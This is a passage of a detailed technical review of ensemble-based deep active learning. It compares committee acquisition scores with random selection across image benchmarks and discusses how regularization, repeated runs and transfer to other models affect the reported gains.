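# Does ensemble-based deep active learning beat random selection in practice?

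## What is active learning, and how does a committee of models choose what to label?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm picks the examples that a human will label next. It belongs to supervised learning, where a model learns from examples paired with correct answers, such as photographs labelled with the name of the object or emails marked as spam. Raw examples are usually easy to collect, but labelling them can take a lot of work. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that a trained linguist can take ten minutes to label one minute of speech word by word, and nearly seven hours to mark its individual sounds. If a model could learn as much from a small, well-chosen fraction of the recordings as from all of them, most of that work would be unnecessary.

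The obvious alternative to active learning is random selection, which means labelling examples drawn uniformly from the available data. An active learning method is only worth using if it beats random selection. One popular method trains several neural networks (statistical models with very many adjustable numbers, called weights) on the same task and asks people to label the examples on which the networks' predictions differ most. Researchers call such a group an ensemble or a committee.

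### The loop

Most active learning work with neural networks is pool-based, meaning that a large stock of unlabelled examples, the pool, exists from the start. Beluch, Genewein and colleagues (2018) ran a typical version on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*.

1. The experimenter draws a small starting set at random and obtains its labels. Here that meant 20 images, balanced across the ten digits.
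2. A model, or a committee of models, trains on the starting set.
3. An acquisition function gives each example in the pool a score for how useful its label is likely to be. To save time, Beluch and colleagues scored a random subsample of 2,000 images in each round.
4. The highest-scoring examples go to a human annotator. The number sent in one round is the batch size, which was 20.
5. The new labels join the old ones, and the model trains again from scratch on the enlarged set.
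6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the labelling budget runs out or the model reaches a target accuracy. The MNIST runs stopped at 1,000 labelled images.

In benchmark studies like this one, the experimenter takes a dataset that is already labeled, hides most of the labels, and reveals each label when the algorithm picks that example. The algorithm picks examples in batches because retraining a network after every single label would take too long. However, the top-scoring examples in a round can be near-copies of one another, which is the problem that prompted *BatchBALD* (2019).

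### Two ways to read a gain

Researchers report the results as a learning curve, which plots accuracy on separate test examples against the number of labels. Settles shows two such curves for a program that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. Accuracy was 0.810 after labeling 30 posts chosen using the model's own uncertainty, and 0.730 after labeling 30 random posts. Researchers can state the gain as the difference in accuracy for the same number of labels, or as the difference in the number of labels each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

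The gap between two learning curves can legitimately be read as accuracy gained or as labels saved, but the two readings can leave very different impressions. Suppose random selection has reached a flat stretch of its curve, where 1,000 more labels add half a percentage point of accuracy. A method that scores half a point higher has then saved 1,000 labels, although few users would notice any difference between the two models. Settles counts one method as superior when its curve lies above the other's at most or all points, which at least rules out claiming superiority from one convenient number of labels.

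Averaging the predictions of several networks tends to raise accuracy whatever data they were trained on, so a committee trained on chosen labels can beat a single network trained on random ones even if choosing the labels didn't help. Beluch and colleagues therefore compared each method with the same model trained on randomly selected labels. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020), Munjal, Hayat and colleagues instead used a committee of five networks only to pick the examples, and a separate single network to classify.

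### From query by committee to deep ensembles

The idea of using disagreement goes back to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992). Its simplest illustration is a game in which a player tries to find a hidden number between 0 and 1. The player names a number and learns whether the hidden one is higher or lower. After a few rounds only a narrow interval remains in doubt, so a randomly named number will usually fall outside it and the player will learn nothing from the answer. Naming the midpoint halves the interval every time, so each answer gives exactly one bit of information.

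For most real models, nobody can compute the midpoint of the version space, the set of rules that fit the labels so far, because its shape is too complicated. Seung and colleagues used a vote instead. They drew an even number of rules at random from the version space, looked for an input that half of them classified as positive and half as negative, and requested its label. As the committee grows, this method approaches exact halving. In their two toy problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but with random examples it fell much more slowly, following an inverse power law. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that even a committee of two achieves the exponential rate, as long as the information gained per query stays above some fixed positive amount.

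On a problem like the guessing game, where ordinary learning might need a million labels, halving needs about 20, according to Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning*. But the 1992 theory assumed that the labels contain no errors and that some rule available to the model fits them all. According to the same survey, when even the best available rule makes mistakes, the advantage shrinks from exponential to a constant factor once the learner is trying to get very close to that rule. The rule's error rate sets the factor, so if it errs on 10% of cases, the saving is roughly tenfold at most. The exponential advantage also applies only in the long run. In the simulations of Seung and colleagues, the committee of two did hardly better than random inputs while examples were still few.

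Neural networks are hard to draw at random from the set that fits the data, so the simplest substitute is to train the same network several times. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five copies by default, each trained on the full dataset with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the examples. Different starting weights are enough to produce different networks because training can settle into many different solutions. Giving each copy its own resampled dataset, the standard method for other kinds of model, made results worse in the paper's experiments. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks do better with more data. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of its members' probabilities.

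Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids this by forming a committee from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off a share of a network's units at each training step to stop the network from memorising its examples. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same input through the network many times, and treats each pass as a committee member. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of one best setting. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used the method to select images for labelling and reported that it needed less than half as many labels as random selection on MNIST.

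The members of a dropout committee share weights, which limits how much they can differ. In *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, Pop and Fulop (2018) projected MNIST onto a two-dimensional map and found that a single dropout network showed almost no uncertainty in large regions unlike anything in the training data. They attribute this to all of the network's passes staying near one solution, while separately initialized networks settle near different ones. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty, and among the most computationally demanding methods.

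### Scoring disagreement

A committee produces several sets of probabilities for each input, and an acquisition function turns them into one number. The choice of function depends on which kind of uncertainty it should find. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels. For example, a smudged digit that half of all readers would call a 4 and half a 9 stays ambiguous no matter how many digits the model is trained on. Active learning aims to label inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, because labeling inputs with mainly aleatoric uncertainty is mostly wasted effort.

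Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability that member $t$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p_c$ its average over all $T$ members. Four scores are common.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the average prediction is:

$$H = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$$

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). Both kinds of uncertainty raise it, so a high value does not show which kind is present.

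BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, subtracts the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

$$\text{BALD} = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big(-\sum_c p_{t,c}\log_2 p_{t,c}\Big)$$

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived BALD from the goal of picking the example whose label is expected to reveal most about the model's parameters. Computing this directly requires the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of parameters, which is usually intractable. But the information a label carries about the parameters equals the information the parameters carry about the label, so Houlsby and colleagues could compute the score from entropies over a handful of classes instead. The score is high when committee members are individually confident but contradict one another, and it responds to epistemic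 uncertainty. When all members count equally, it equals an older committee measure that Settles describes, the average divergence of each member's prediction from the committee's average. The paper also applied BALD to preference comparisons, in which a person says which of two items is better.

Variation ratio looks only at each member's top choice. If $f$ members vote for the most popular class,

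$$v = 1 - \frac{f}{T}$$

Counting votes measures disagreement crudely, because a vote cast with 51% confidence counts as much as one cast with 99%. On a truly ambiguous input, tiny accidental differences between members can split the vote, so the count also reflects some aleatoric uncertainty.

Variance across members is the average squared distance of the members' probabilities from their mean, averaged over the $C$ classes:

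$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{t,c}-\bar p_c)^2$$

Like BALD it is zero when all members agree, and it responds to epistemic uncertainty.

### Five members, two inputs

Suppose a committee of five models is classifying inputs into two classes. On input A, all five give class 1 a probability of 0.55. On input B, three give it 0.9 and two give it 0.1, so the average is 0.58.

| Score | Input A | Input B | Ranked first |
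|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.993 | 0.981 | A |
| Average entropy of members (bits) | 0.993 | 0.469 | (not a score) |
| BALD (bits) | 0 | 0.51 | B |
| Variation ratio | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| Variance across members | 0 | 0.154 | B |

Entropy ranks A slightly ahead of B because 0.55 is closer to an even split than 0.58, but the two inputs are uncertain for different reasons. On A the members agree that the two labels are about equally likely, and one more label will probably teach them little. On B at least two of the five members will be confidently wrong whatever the label turns out to be, and that label will correct them. BALD, variation ratio and variance all rank B first. Houlsby and colleagues warn that methods that don't distinguish these cases can keep returning to the noisiest part of the data.

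Studies define the variation ratio differently, which matters when comparing their results. Beluch and colleagues count votes, as in the table. Gal and colleagues use one minus the highest average probability, which gives 0.45 for A and 0.42 for B and reverses the ranking.

The split between the two uncertainties is also less solid than the example makes it look. Five networks that have never seen anything like input A might all predict about 0.55 out of shared ignorance, and BALD would still be zero. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its features. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with ensembles. If the five members are treated as five candidate models, their disagreement on B is epistemic, but if their average is treated as one model that predicts 0.58,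 all 0.98 bits count as aleatoric, although no prediction has changed.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two quantities are highly correlated in practice, and that the epistemic part shrinks as networks grow larger. It attributes some of the shrinkage to the arithmetic of small committees, which cannot produce every combination of the two values, and finds that adding members helps. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes BALD's target because a label can reveal a lot about a network's parameters without improving the predictions that matter. Beluch and colleagues had already found that selecting on epistemic uncertainty alone gave no better results than their other scores, so the ranking in the table is a reason to expect BALD to do well but doesn't guarantee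 it.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

Selecting images with an ensemble requires much more training than selecting them at random. In the MNIST experiment, going from 20 labels to 1,000 in steps of 20 takes 49 rounds of selection, and each round needs five freshly trained networks. That makes 245 training runs before the final model, while selecting the 980 images at random requires training only the final model. The extra computing is trivial for a small digit classifier, but with a large model it could cost more than the labels it saves.

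Random selection also doesn't depend on a model, so a poor model can't distort it. In the MNIST loop, the first scores come from networks trained on only 20 images, and those networks' errors affect which images are labelled next. Settles adds that committees may use labels on outliers, which are unusual examples that the models disagree about but that resemble little else in the data.

With each round, the chosen sample looks less like the data it came from, whereas a random sample would still resemble it. Dasgupta calls this sampling bias and considers it the most fundamental challenge in active learning. In his example, the data fall into four groups along a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points. From left to right, the first group is negative, the second is positive, the third is half negative and half positive, and the fourth is positive. The learner must choose a single cut,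 classifying everything to the left as negative and everything to the right as positive. The best cut falls just before the second group and misclassifies 2.5% of the data.

A small random starting set will probably come entirely from the two big groups, so the first cut falls in the middle, in the third group. The algorithm then queries the points nearest its cut, so this query and every later one also fall in the third group. Because it never queries the second group, it converges to a cut with 5% error, no matter how many labels it gets. Random selection would have reached the second group after about 20 labels on average.

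A committee can avoid this problem if its members' cuts vary widely enough. Dasgupta describes algorithms that keep track of every cut still compatible with the labels. Some of those cuts fall on one side of the second group and some on the other, so the algorithm detects disagreement there and requests a label. Five networks trained on the same 20 examples cover far fewer of the possible cuts. If all five put the cut in the third group, their disagreement score for the second group is zero.

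## How much did the first ensemble studies gain over random selection?

Dasgupta's example of four groups shows that a committee trained on a few labels can overlook part of the data, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real images. Beluch and colleagues tested ensembles on four image datasets. Within months, Chitta, Alvarez and Lesnikowski called ensembles the state of the art for active learning on images in their paper *Large-Scale Visual Active Learning with Deep Probabilistic Ensembles* (2018).

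Each ensemble in the Bosch study contained five networks with the same architecture and training images, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the images. The best-performing score was the variation ratio. With five members and ten classes, it can take only five values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), so many images tie.

Beluch and colleagues compared the ensemble with a dropout committee of 25 passes and with a single network, selecting the images where its prediction had the highest entropy. They also tried two geometric methods, which select images that cover the pool well instead of images with uncertain predictions. One of these, the core-set method, repeatedly adds the image furthest from everything labelled so far.

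| Dataset | Network | Starting set | Batch size | Final number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | small, 2 convolutional layers | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | small, 4 convolutional layers | 200 | 400 | 9,800 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 500 | 2,000 | 14,500 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye scans) | InceptionV3 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet-50 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 280,000 |

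### Separating the ensemble from the selection

The most detailed results are for DenseNet, a large network, on CIFAR-10. This table gives the number of labels each method needed to reach each of three accuracy levels, averaged over five runs.

| Accuracy | Single network, random | Single network, own entropy | Ensemble, random | Ensemble, variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,661 | 6,711 | 6,032 | 4,718 |
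| 85% | 13,300 | 9,959 | 9,613 | 7,053 |
| 87.5% | not reached | 12,453 | 12,830 | 9,187 |

A single network trained on random images needed 13,300 labels to reach 85% accuracy. An ensemble of five networks, trained on images selected using the ensemble's predictions, needed 7,053, or 47% fewer. Part of that reduction comes from averaging the five networks rather than from the choice of images.

With randomly selected images, going from one network to an ensemble of five cuts the number of labels needed from 13,300 to 9,613, a saving of about 3,700. Using the ensemble to select the images cuts it further to 7,053, saving about 2,600 more. So roughly 60% of the total saving comes from the ensemble being a better classifier, which doesn't require active learning.

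The other 2,600 labels are a real gain from selection. The gap is more than five times the standard deviation between runs, which was about 450 labels for random selection and 205 for the variation ratio. But a single network gained a similar percentage from selection. Choosing images by its own entropy cut the labels it needed from 13,300 to 9,959, or 25%, while selection saved the ensemble 27%. The paper's headline figure is that the ensemble needs 29.2% fewer labels than the single network when both choose their images. Most of that difference again comes from the ensemble being a better classifier, since it already needs 28% fewer labels when both train on random images.

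The ensemble looks more useful elsewhere on the curve. To reach 80% accuracy, active selection needed 22% fewer labels than random selection with the ensemble and 12% fewer with the single network. Averaged over most of the CIFAR-10 curve, the ensemble beat its own random baseline by 3.19 percentage points, compared with 2.30 for the single network and 2.23 for dropout. On MNIST, the ensemble gained 3.96 points, the single network 2.87, and dropout 3.98. Choosing images with the ensemble therefore gained about one percentage point more than choosing them by a single network's uncertainty.

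Other work supports a modest estimate. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) compared a single text classifier with a committee of five and concluded that the committee may offer little benefit for choosing examples. On CIFAR-10, *probly* (2026) attributes the advantage of its strongest methods mainly to ensembles being better predictors. Even when trained on randomly chosen images, those methods matched a base model that used margin sampling, which selects the images for which the model's two most likely classes are closest in probability.

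### ImageNet and eye disease

On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, the ensemble took longer to beat random selection. The two were level until 160,000 labels, when the ensemble's selections gave 38.3% accuracy and random selections gave 37.2%. At 240,000 labels the figures were 45.8% and 43.9%, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point over three runs. At 280,000 they were 49.4% and 47.0%, but those results come from a single run.

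These gains look smaller when measured in labels saved. Linear interpolation between the last two random-selection results gives 45.8% at about 265,000 labels, so ensemble selection saved about 25,000 labels, or 9%. This took five rounds of selection with five ResNet-50 networks each, or 25 training runs before the final model. Beluch and colleagues think smaller batches would have improved results faster, though these would also require more training runs.

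*Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning* (2019) tested much larger budgets on the same dataset. It used ensembles to pick 80% of ImageNet, trained a model on that subset, and got 1.1% better accuracy than with a random 80%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of models in the committee. The committee only picked the images, so the gain came from selection. Its small size also shows how little selection can add when the budget covers most of the pool.

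The retinopathy test is closer to a practical application, because labelling eye scans requires trained specialists. Beluch and colleagues reduced the task to two classes, healthy eyes and eyes with disease serious enough to refer, and 19.34% of the images were in the second class. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With 21,000 labels, the ensemble reached an AUC of 0.983 when trained on images it selected and 0.965 when trained on random ones, so selection reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.5% to 1.7%.

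Much of this gain probably comes from the ensemble picking more diseased eyes. After four rounds, its labelled set contained 74.7% of all the diseased eyes available for training, and the random set contained 30.6%. If the training images had the same mix as the whole dataset, nearly half of the ensemble's labels went to diseased eyes, compared with about a fifth under random selection. Unlabelled diseased eyes then ran low, and a fifth round would have added fewer of them than random selection. When an important class is rare, any selection method can gain by finding more of it. The balanced CIFAR-10 and MNIST datasets don't offer that opportunity, although class imbalance may not explain gains in general.

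### Why the dropout committee chose worse

A dropout committee takes much less compute than an ensemble, so it matters why it did worse on CIFAR-10. The number of members wasn't the reason, because an ensemble of three networks still beat a dropout committee with many more forward passes, and using seven networks instead of three made little difference. Beluch and colleagues then removed the differences between the two kinds of committee one at a time.

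Giving all five ensemble members the images in the same order during training had a negligible effect. Giving them the same starting weights lowered accuracy significantly, which fits the idea that networks with different starting weights settle on different solutions, but this drop didn't account for the whole gap.

The next test was of capacity. Each dropout pass uses only part of the network, so each member of a dropout committee is effectively a smaller model. When Beluch and colleagues shrank the ensemble's networks to match, the ensemble's accuracy fell roughly to dropout's level. Enlarging the dropout network instead, so that the same number of units stayed active, brought almost no benefit and didn't close the gap.

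They also trained a dropout network on the images the ensemble had chosen, and an ensemble on the images the dropout network had chosen. The ensemble did only marginally better than the dropout network when both were trained on the same images, whichever of them had chosen the images. They conclude that the ensemble method did better because it picked better images, not because the ensemble was a more accurate classifier.

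This seems to contradict the arithmetic above, where the better classifier accounts for most of the saving, but the label counts come from DenseNet and the swaps used the small four-layer network. On that small network, the same paper reports little difference between the methods apart from the geometric ones, so the swap test explains only a small gap. The choice of network also mattered for the core-set method, which was significantly worse than random selection on the small network and better on DenseNet.

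The ensemble's probabilities were also better calibrated when labels were few, meaning predictions made with 80% confidence came closer to being right 80% of the time. With enough labels, ensembles and dropout were about equally well calibrated.

Pop and Fulop combined the two kinds of committee by training three dropout networks from different random starts and running each one 100 times per image. On MNIST they added 10 images per round up to 1,000 labels, and on CIFAR-10 they added 100 per round up to 10,000. They repeated each experiment three times. The combination was more accurate than a single dropout network on both datasets, and more accurate than three ordinary networks.

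The single dropout network had chosen very unevenly among the ten digits, especially in the first 100 images. Pop and Fulop trained a network on all 60,000 images to check whether the favoured digits were harder and so deserved more labels, but they weren't the ones this network found most uncertain. They also trained an ordinary ensemble on the images chosen by the combined committee, and its accuracy rose, so some of the improvement came from the images themselves. However, they report gains over a single dropout network, not over random selection, so their study is evidence about which committee chooses better but doesn't show how much either gains over random selection. The ranking isn't settled either. Rakesh (2021), in *Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning*, argues that a Bayesian network that allows a broader range of possible weights than dropout does can beat both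 dropout and ensembles.

### A second measurement of the same split

Chitta and colleagues ran single networks and ensembles with both random and active selection, so their results also let us separate the gain from ensembling from the gain from active selection, on three datasets. They used ensembles of eight ResNet-18 networks and ran three trials per result. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they started with 2,000 random labels and doubled the labelled set each round. The active versions chose the images with the highest predictive entropy.

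They also proposed a variant, the Deep Probabilistic Ensemble, intended to behave more like a Bayesian neural network. Its eight members are trained together, not separately as in an ordinary ensemble, with a penalty on the spread of each weight across the members. The penalty is large when the members' values for a weight are almost identical, and it also discourages values that are very far apart. The table gives accuracy in percent at the largest budget for each dataset.

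| Dataset and labels | Single, random | Single, active | Ensemble, random | Ensemble, active | Probabilistic ensemble, random | Probabilistic ensemble, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16,000 | 90.41 | 93.57 | 91.12 | 94.13 | 91.08 | 94.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 16,000 | 63.87 | 65.18 | 66.43 | 69.68 | 66.65 | 70.12 |
| ImageNet, 51,200 | 56.22 | 55.81 | 64.15 | 67.25 | 64.06 | 67.28 |

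Active selection improved the ordinary ensemble by 3.0 to 3.3 points over random selection on all three datasets. Under random selection, ensembling added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on ImageNet. Selection therefore contributed more than ensembling on CIFAR-10, whereas ensembling contributed more in the Bosch study. The special training penalty improved results with active selection by at most half a point.

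The ImageNet row is the best evidence in either paper that an ensemble chooses images better than a single network. The single network did slightly worse when it chose its own images than with random ones, while the ensemble gained 3.1 points. In the Bosch study, 40,000 random ImageNet labels gave only 16% accuracy, so the two groups must have trained or scored their networks very differently, and only the gaps within each paper are worth comparing.

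It's less clear that the committee helps because its members disagree. Chitta and colleagues compared five scores and found no significant difference between them. On CIFAR-10 with 16,000 labels, BALD reached 93.97% accuracy, while the sum of the members' own entropies, which ignores disagreement, reached 94.10%. Beluch and colleagues got no improvement from epistemic uncertainty alone, but they tested it only with dropout committees, which left open whether a true ensemble would do better. Chitta's comparison suggests that it wouldn't, at least on these datasets.

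Chitta and colleagues also applied the method to street scenes, where the model must label every pixel. They measured overlap, the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. With 32% of the data labelled, selection raised the average overlap from 48.4% to 50.1% for the probabilistic ensemble and to 49.1% for an ordinary one. The largest gain, from 16.9% to 36.8%, was on motorcycles, which appear only 240 times in the training data. Here too, the main benefit was finding rare examples.

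Comparisons across papers are riskier. The workshop version of *Deep Probabilistic Ensembles* (Chitta, Alvarez and Lesnikowski, 2018) reports 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels and lists the Bosch ensemble at 85%. Chitta and colleagues copied the 85% instead of rerunning the method, and it doesn't fit the Bosch results, in which the ensemble reached 87.5% with only 9,187 labels. The 85% seems to be the accuracy that Beluch and colleagues reported for the core-set method.

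The training recipe also made a large difference. Chitta and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 on randomly cropped and flipped images, and it reached 86.4% accuracy with 8,000 random labels. The Bosch ensemble of five DenseNets reached about 86% with the same number of labels, even though it chose its own images. Changing the network and training recipe therefore improved accuracy about as much as the ensemble and its selection combined. Later studies that trained all the methods more carefully often failed to reproduce the early gains.

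## Do the gains survive better training and repeated runs?

The early ensemble studies reported gains of roughly two to three points over random selection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly from three to five runs per method. Munjal and colleagues (first posted in 2020, published in 2022) checked whether gains like these hold up by comparing random selection with seven other methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One was an ensemble of five separate VGG16 networks (a standard image classifier) that scored images by variation ratio, as in the Bosch study. Two others used Monte Carlo dropout, one with predictive entropy and one with BALD.

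### Twenty-five runs per method

Chance affects an active learning experiment through the choice of starting set and through training, where the network's initial weights and the order of the images are random. To measure both effects, Munjal and colleagues drew five starting sets, each with 10% of the training images, and trained five times from each one, for 25 runs per method. Every method added another 10% of the images per round until 40% had labels.

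The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 1 to 2.5 points, about as large as the gains in many earlier papers. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labelled, random selection had the highest average accuracy at 80.36%, followed by dropout with entropy at 80.25%. No method differed significantly from random selection in an analysis of variance with pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons.

The supplement gives results for each starting set separately. Averaging them shows how the ensemble did (accuracy in percent):

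| Dataset | Share labelled | Random selection | Five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 76.83 | 76.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 80.36 | 80.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 82.16 | 82.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 35.72 | 34.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 43.23 | 42.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 49.03 | 48.32 |

The ensemble matched random selection on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, but results varied with the starting set. With 30% of the data labelled, the ensemble beat random selection by 1.2 points on one CIFAR-10 starting set and lost by 1.1 points on another. Each figure is an average of five runs, so a group that used only one starting set could have reported either result in good faith.

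A null result can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a real gain. With 25 runs per method and a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 0.3 to 0.7 points. This experiment could therefore easily have missed a true gain of half a point from the ensemble, but it would almost certainly have detected one of three points.

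Batch size is a possible explanation. Adding 10% of CIFAR-10 means choosing about 5,000 images at once, while the Bosch study chose 400 or 2,000. Munjal and colleagues reran the comparison with batches half as large. With 40% of the images labelled, the ensemble reached 82.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and random selection reached 82.17%.

They lacked the resources to train an ensemble on ImageNet, so this paper doesn't test the ImageNet gains reported in earlier ensemble studies. They did run two other methods there, the core-set method and VAAL, which trains a separate network to find images unlike the labelled ones. In the first run both beat random selection at every budget, but when they repeated the experiment, random selection was ahead of both with 15% of the images labelled.

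### How many runs are enough?

In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading a small number of runs can be. They ran margin sampling, the best method in their benchmark, 100 times on Splice, a small tabular dataset. The average of all 100 runs was better than random selection. To imitate the usual research practice, they then averaged only a few of the 100 runs, picked at random.

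With three or five runs, some of these averages fell below random selection and others were far above it. Two groups following the same procedure could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same method on the same data. With 50 runs, every average came out close to the true one. Some of that agreement comes from overlap, since two draws of 50 from the same 100 runs will share about 25 of them. But averages of 50 runs would be more reliable even without this overlap, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 50 runs have about a quarter of the error of three.

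Werner and colleagues therefore ran every experiment 50 times. To check how much the number of runs mattered, they twice picked three runs per method at random and recomputed the ranking of all methods. The overall order changed little because it averages over many datasets, but results on single datasets changed a lot. On Splice, entropy sampling had an average rank of 11.0 in one draw and 6.7 in the other.

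The benchmark's only committee method is BALD with Monte Carlo dropout, which is not a literal ensemble. The table shows average ranks over 50 runs, where 1 is best and 13 is worst. The datasets are tabular (Splice, DNA and USPS), image (CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST) and text (TopV2 and News).

| Method | Splice | DNA | USPS | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | TopV2 | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
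| Margin sampling | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| BALD (dropout) | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Random selection | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

BALD was the best practical method on Splice and the worst of all methods on CIFAR-10. It clearly beat random selection on three of the seven datasets and was about level with it on USPS and TopV2. Werner and colleagues also tested training only a single layer on top of features from a pretrained network. In that setup, BALD ranked slightly worse than random selection on average, 8.3 against 7.6.

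These results probably overstate the benefit of active learning, because Werner and colleagues chose the tabular datasets partly for showing a significant gap between most active methods and random selection. They wanted datasets that could separate good methods from bad ones. That is reasonable for ranking, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to how often active learning would help on a new dataset.

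### Better training raises the baseline

The second half of the retest by Munjal and colleagues concerned how well the networks were trained. A large network trained on few labels tends to memorise its training images, and regularization techniques discourage this. Most active learning studies had used only basic regularization, apparently on the assumption that a method that beats random selection with ordinary training would also beat it with better training.

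To test that assumption, Munjal and colleagues added two techniques. Random augmentation applies randomly chosen distortions to each training image, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Stochastic weight averaging averages the network's weights from several points in training. With a randomly chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 labelled, the network reached 69.5% accuracy with neither technique, about 75% with one of them, and 79.9% with both.

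These gains are much larger than any gain from selection in the same study. With both techniques, random selection reached 86.2% accuracy using 20% of the labels, compared with 82.6% using 40% without them. The techniques add little computation and saved more than 10,000 labels. In the Bosch study, choosing images with an ensemble saved about 2,600 labels at 85% accuracy.

The techniques improved every selection method by about as much as they improved random selection, and the differences between methods became negligible. Results also varied less from run to run. Munjal and colleagues concluded that many published gains came from poorly regularized networks rather than from better choices of images.

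The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, could also create or remove a gain. A ResNet-18 network trained with the Adam optimizer on a labelled 30% of CIFAR-10 reached 79.6% accuracy when VAAL chose the images and 77.3% when they were chosen at random. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), another standard optimizer, the figures were 83.8% and 84.1%. Switching to SGD improved random selection by almost seven points and eliminated VAAL's advantage.

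Weak training also explains why results from different papers are hard to compare. Yoo and Kweon (2019) and Tran and colleagues (2019) reported accuracies 13 points apart for random selection with 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled, although Munjal and colleagues describe the settings as identical. Random selection has no scoring rule that could explain the difference, so it must come from the training or the code.

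Differences between random baselines can be large enough to hide the effect of any selection method. For the VAAL paper, Munjal and colleagues list a random baseline of 68.2% on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels. Their own network reached 77.3% with randomly selected labels, without the extra regularization. A selection method that scored 73% would look about five points better than random selection against the first baseline and about four points worse against the second. A comparison with random selection is therefore informative only when both use the same training setup.

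Better training doesn't always remove the gain. Chitta and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 with 16,000 randomly selected labels, slightly better than the 89.7% that Munjal and colleagues' regularized baseline reached with about 20,000. Active selection still added about three points, both with a single network and with an ensemble of eight. Chitta and colleagues ran only three trials per result, but a three-point gain probably isn't chance if their runs varied as little as those of well-regularized networks usually do. The two studies used different networks, starting sets and batch sizes, and it isn't clear which of these accounts for the disagreement.

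### When one model chooses and another learns

People often keep a labelled dataset much longer than the model used to select it. A company might replace its image classifier every year and train each new one on the same labels. Randomly chosen examples should serve the next model as well as the last, but examples chosen to fix one model's weaknesses might not help a model with different weaknesses.

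Werner and colleagues cite *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2019) and a later study by Zhou and colleagues for the finding that actively chosen data transfers poorly to a different architecture, and can transfer poorly even to the same architecture with new starting weights. If so, an experiment that fixes every random seed to reduce noise could measure a gain that disappears when someone retrains the model. Werner and colleagues therefore chose many repetitions over fixed seeds.

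Munjal and colleagues included an ensemble in a transfer test. Five VGG16 networks chose the images, and the researchers then trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet on them. On CIFAR-10, training on these images instead of random ones never raised accuracy by more than half a point, and at one budget it lowered accuracy by a full point. But the images hadn't helped VGG16 either, so the test can't show whether a real gain would have transferred.

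Clearer evidence of harm comes from simpler models. *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification* (Lu, Li and Lin, 2023) studied two versions of uncertainty sampling, which labels the examples a single model is least sure about. In one, the same model chose the examples and learned from them. That model was a support vector machine (SVM), which can draw curved boundaries between classes. In the other, logistic regression, which draws only straight boundaries, chose the examples for the SVM.

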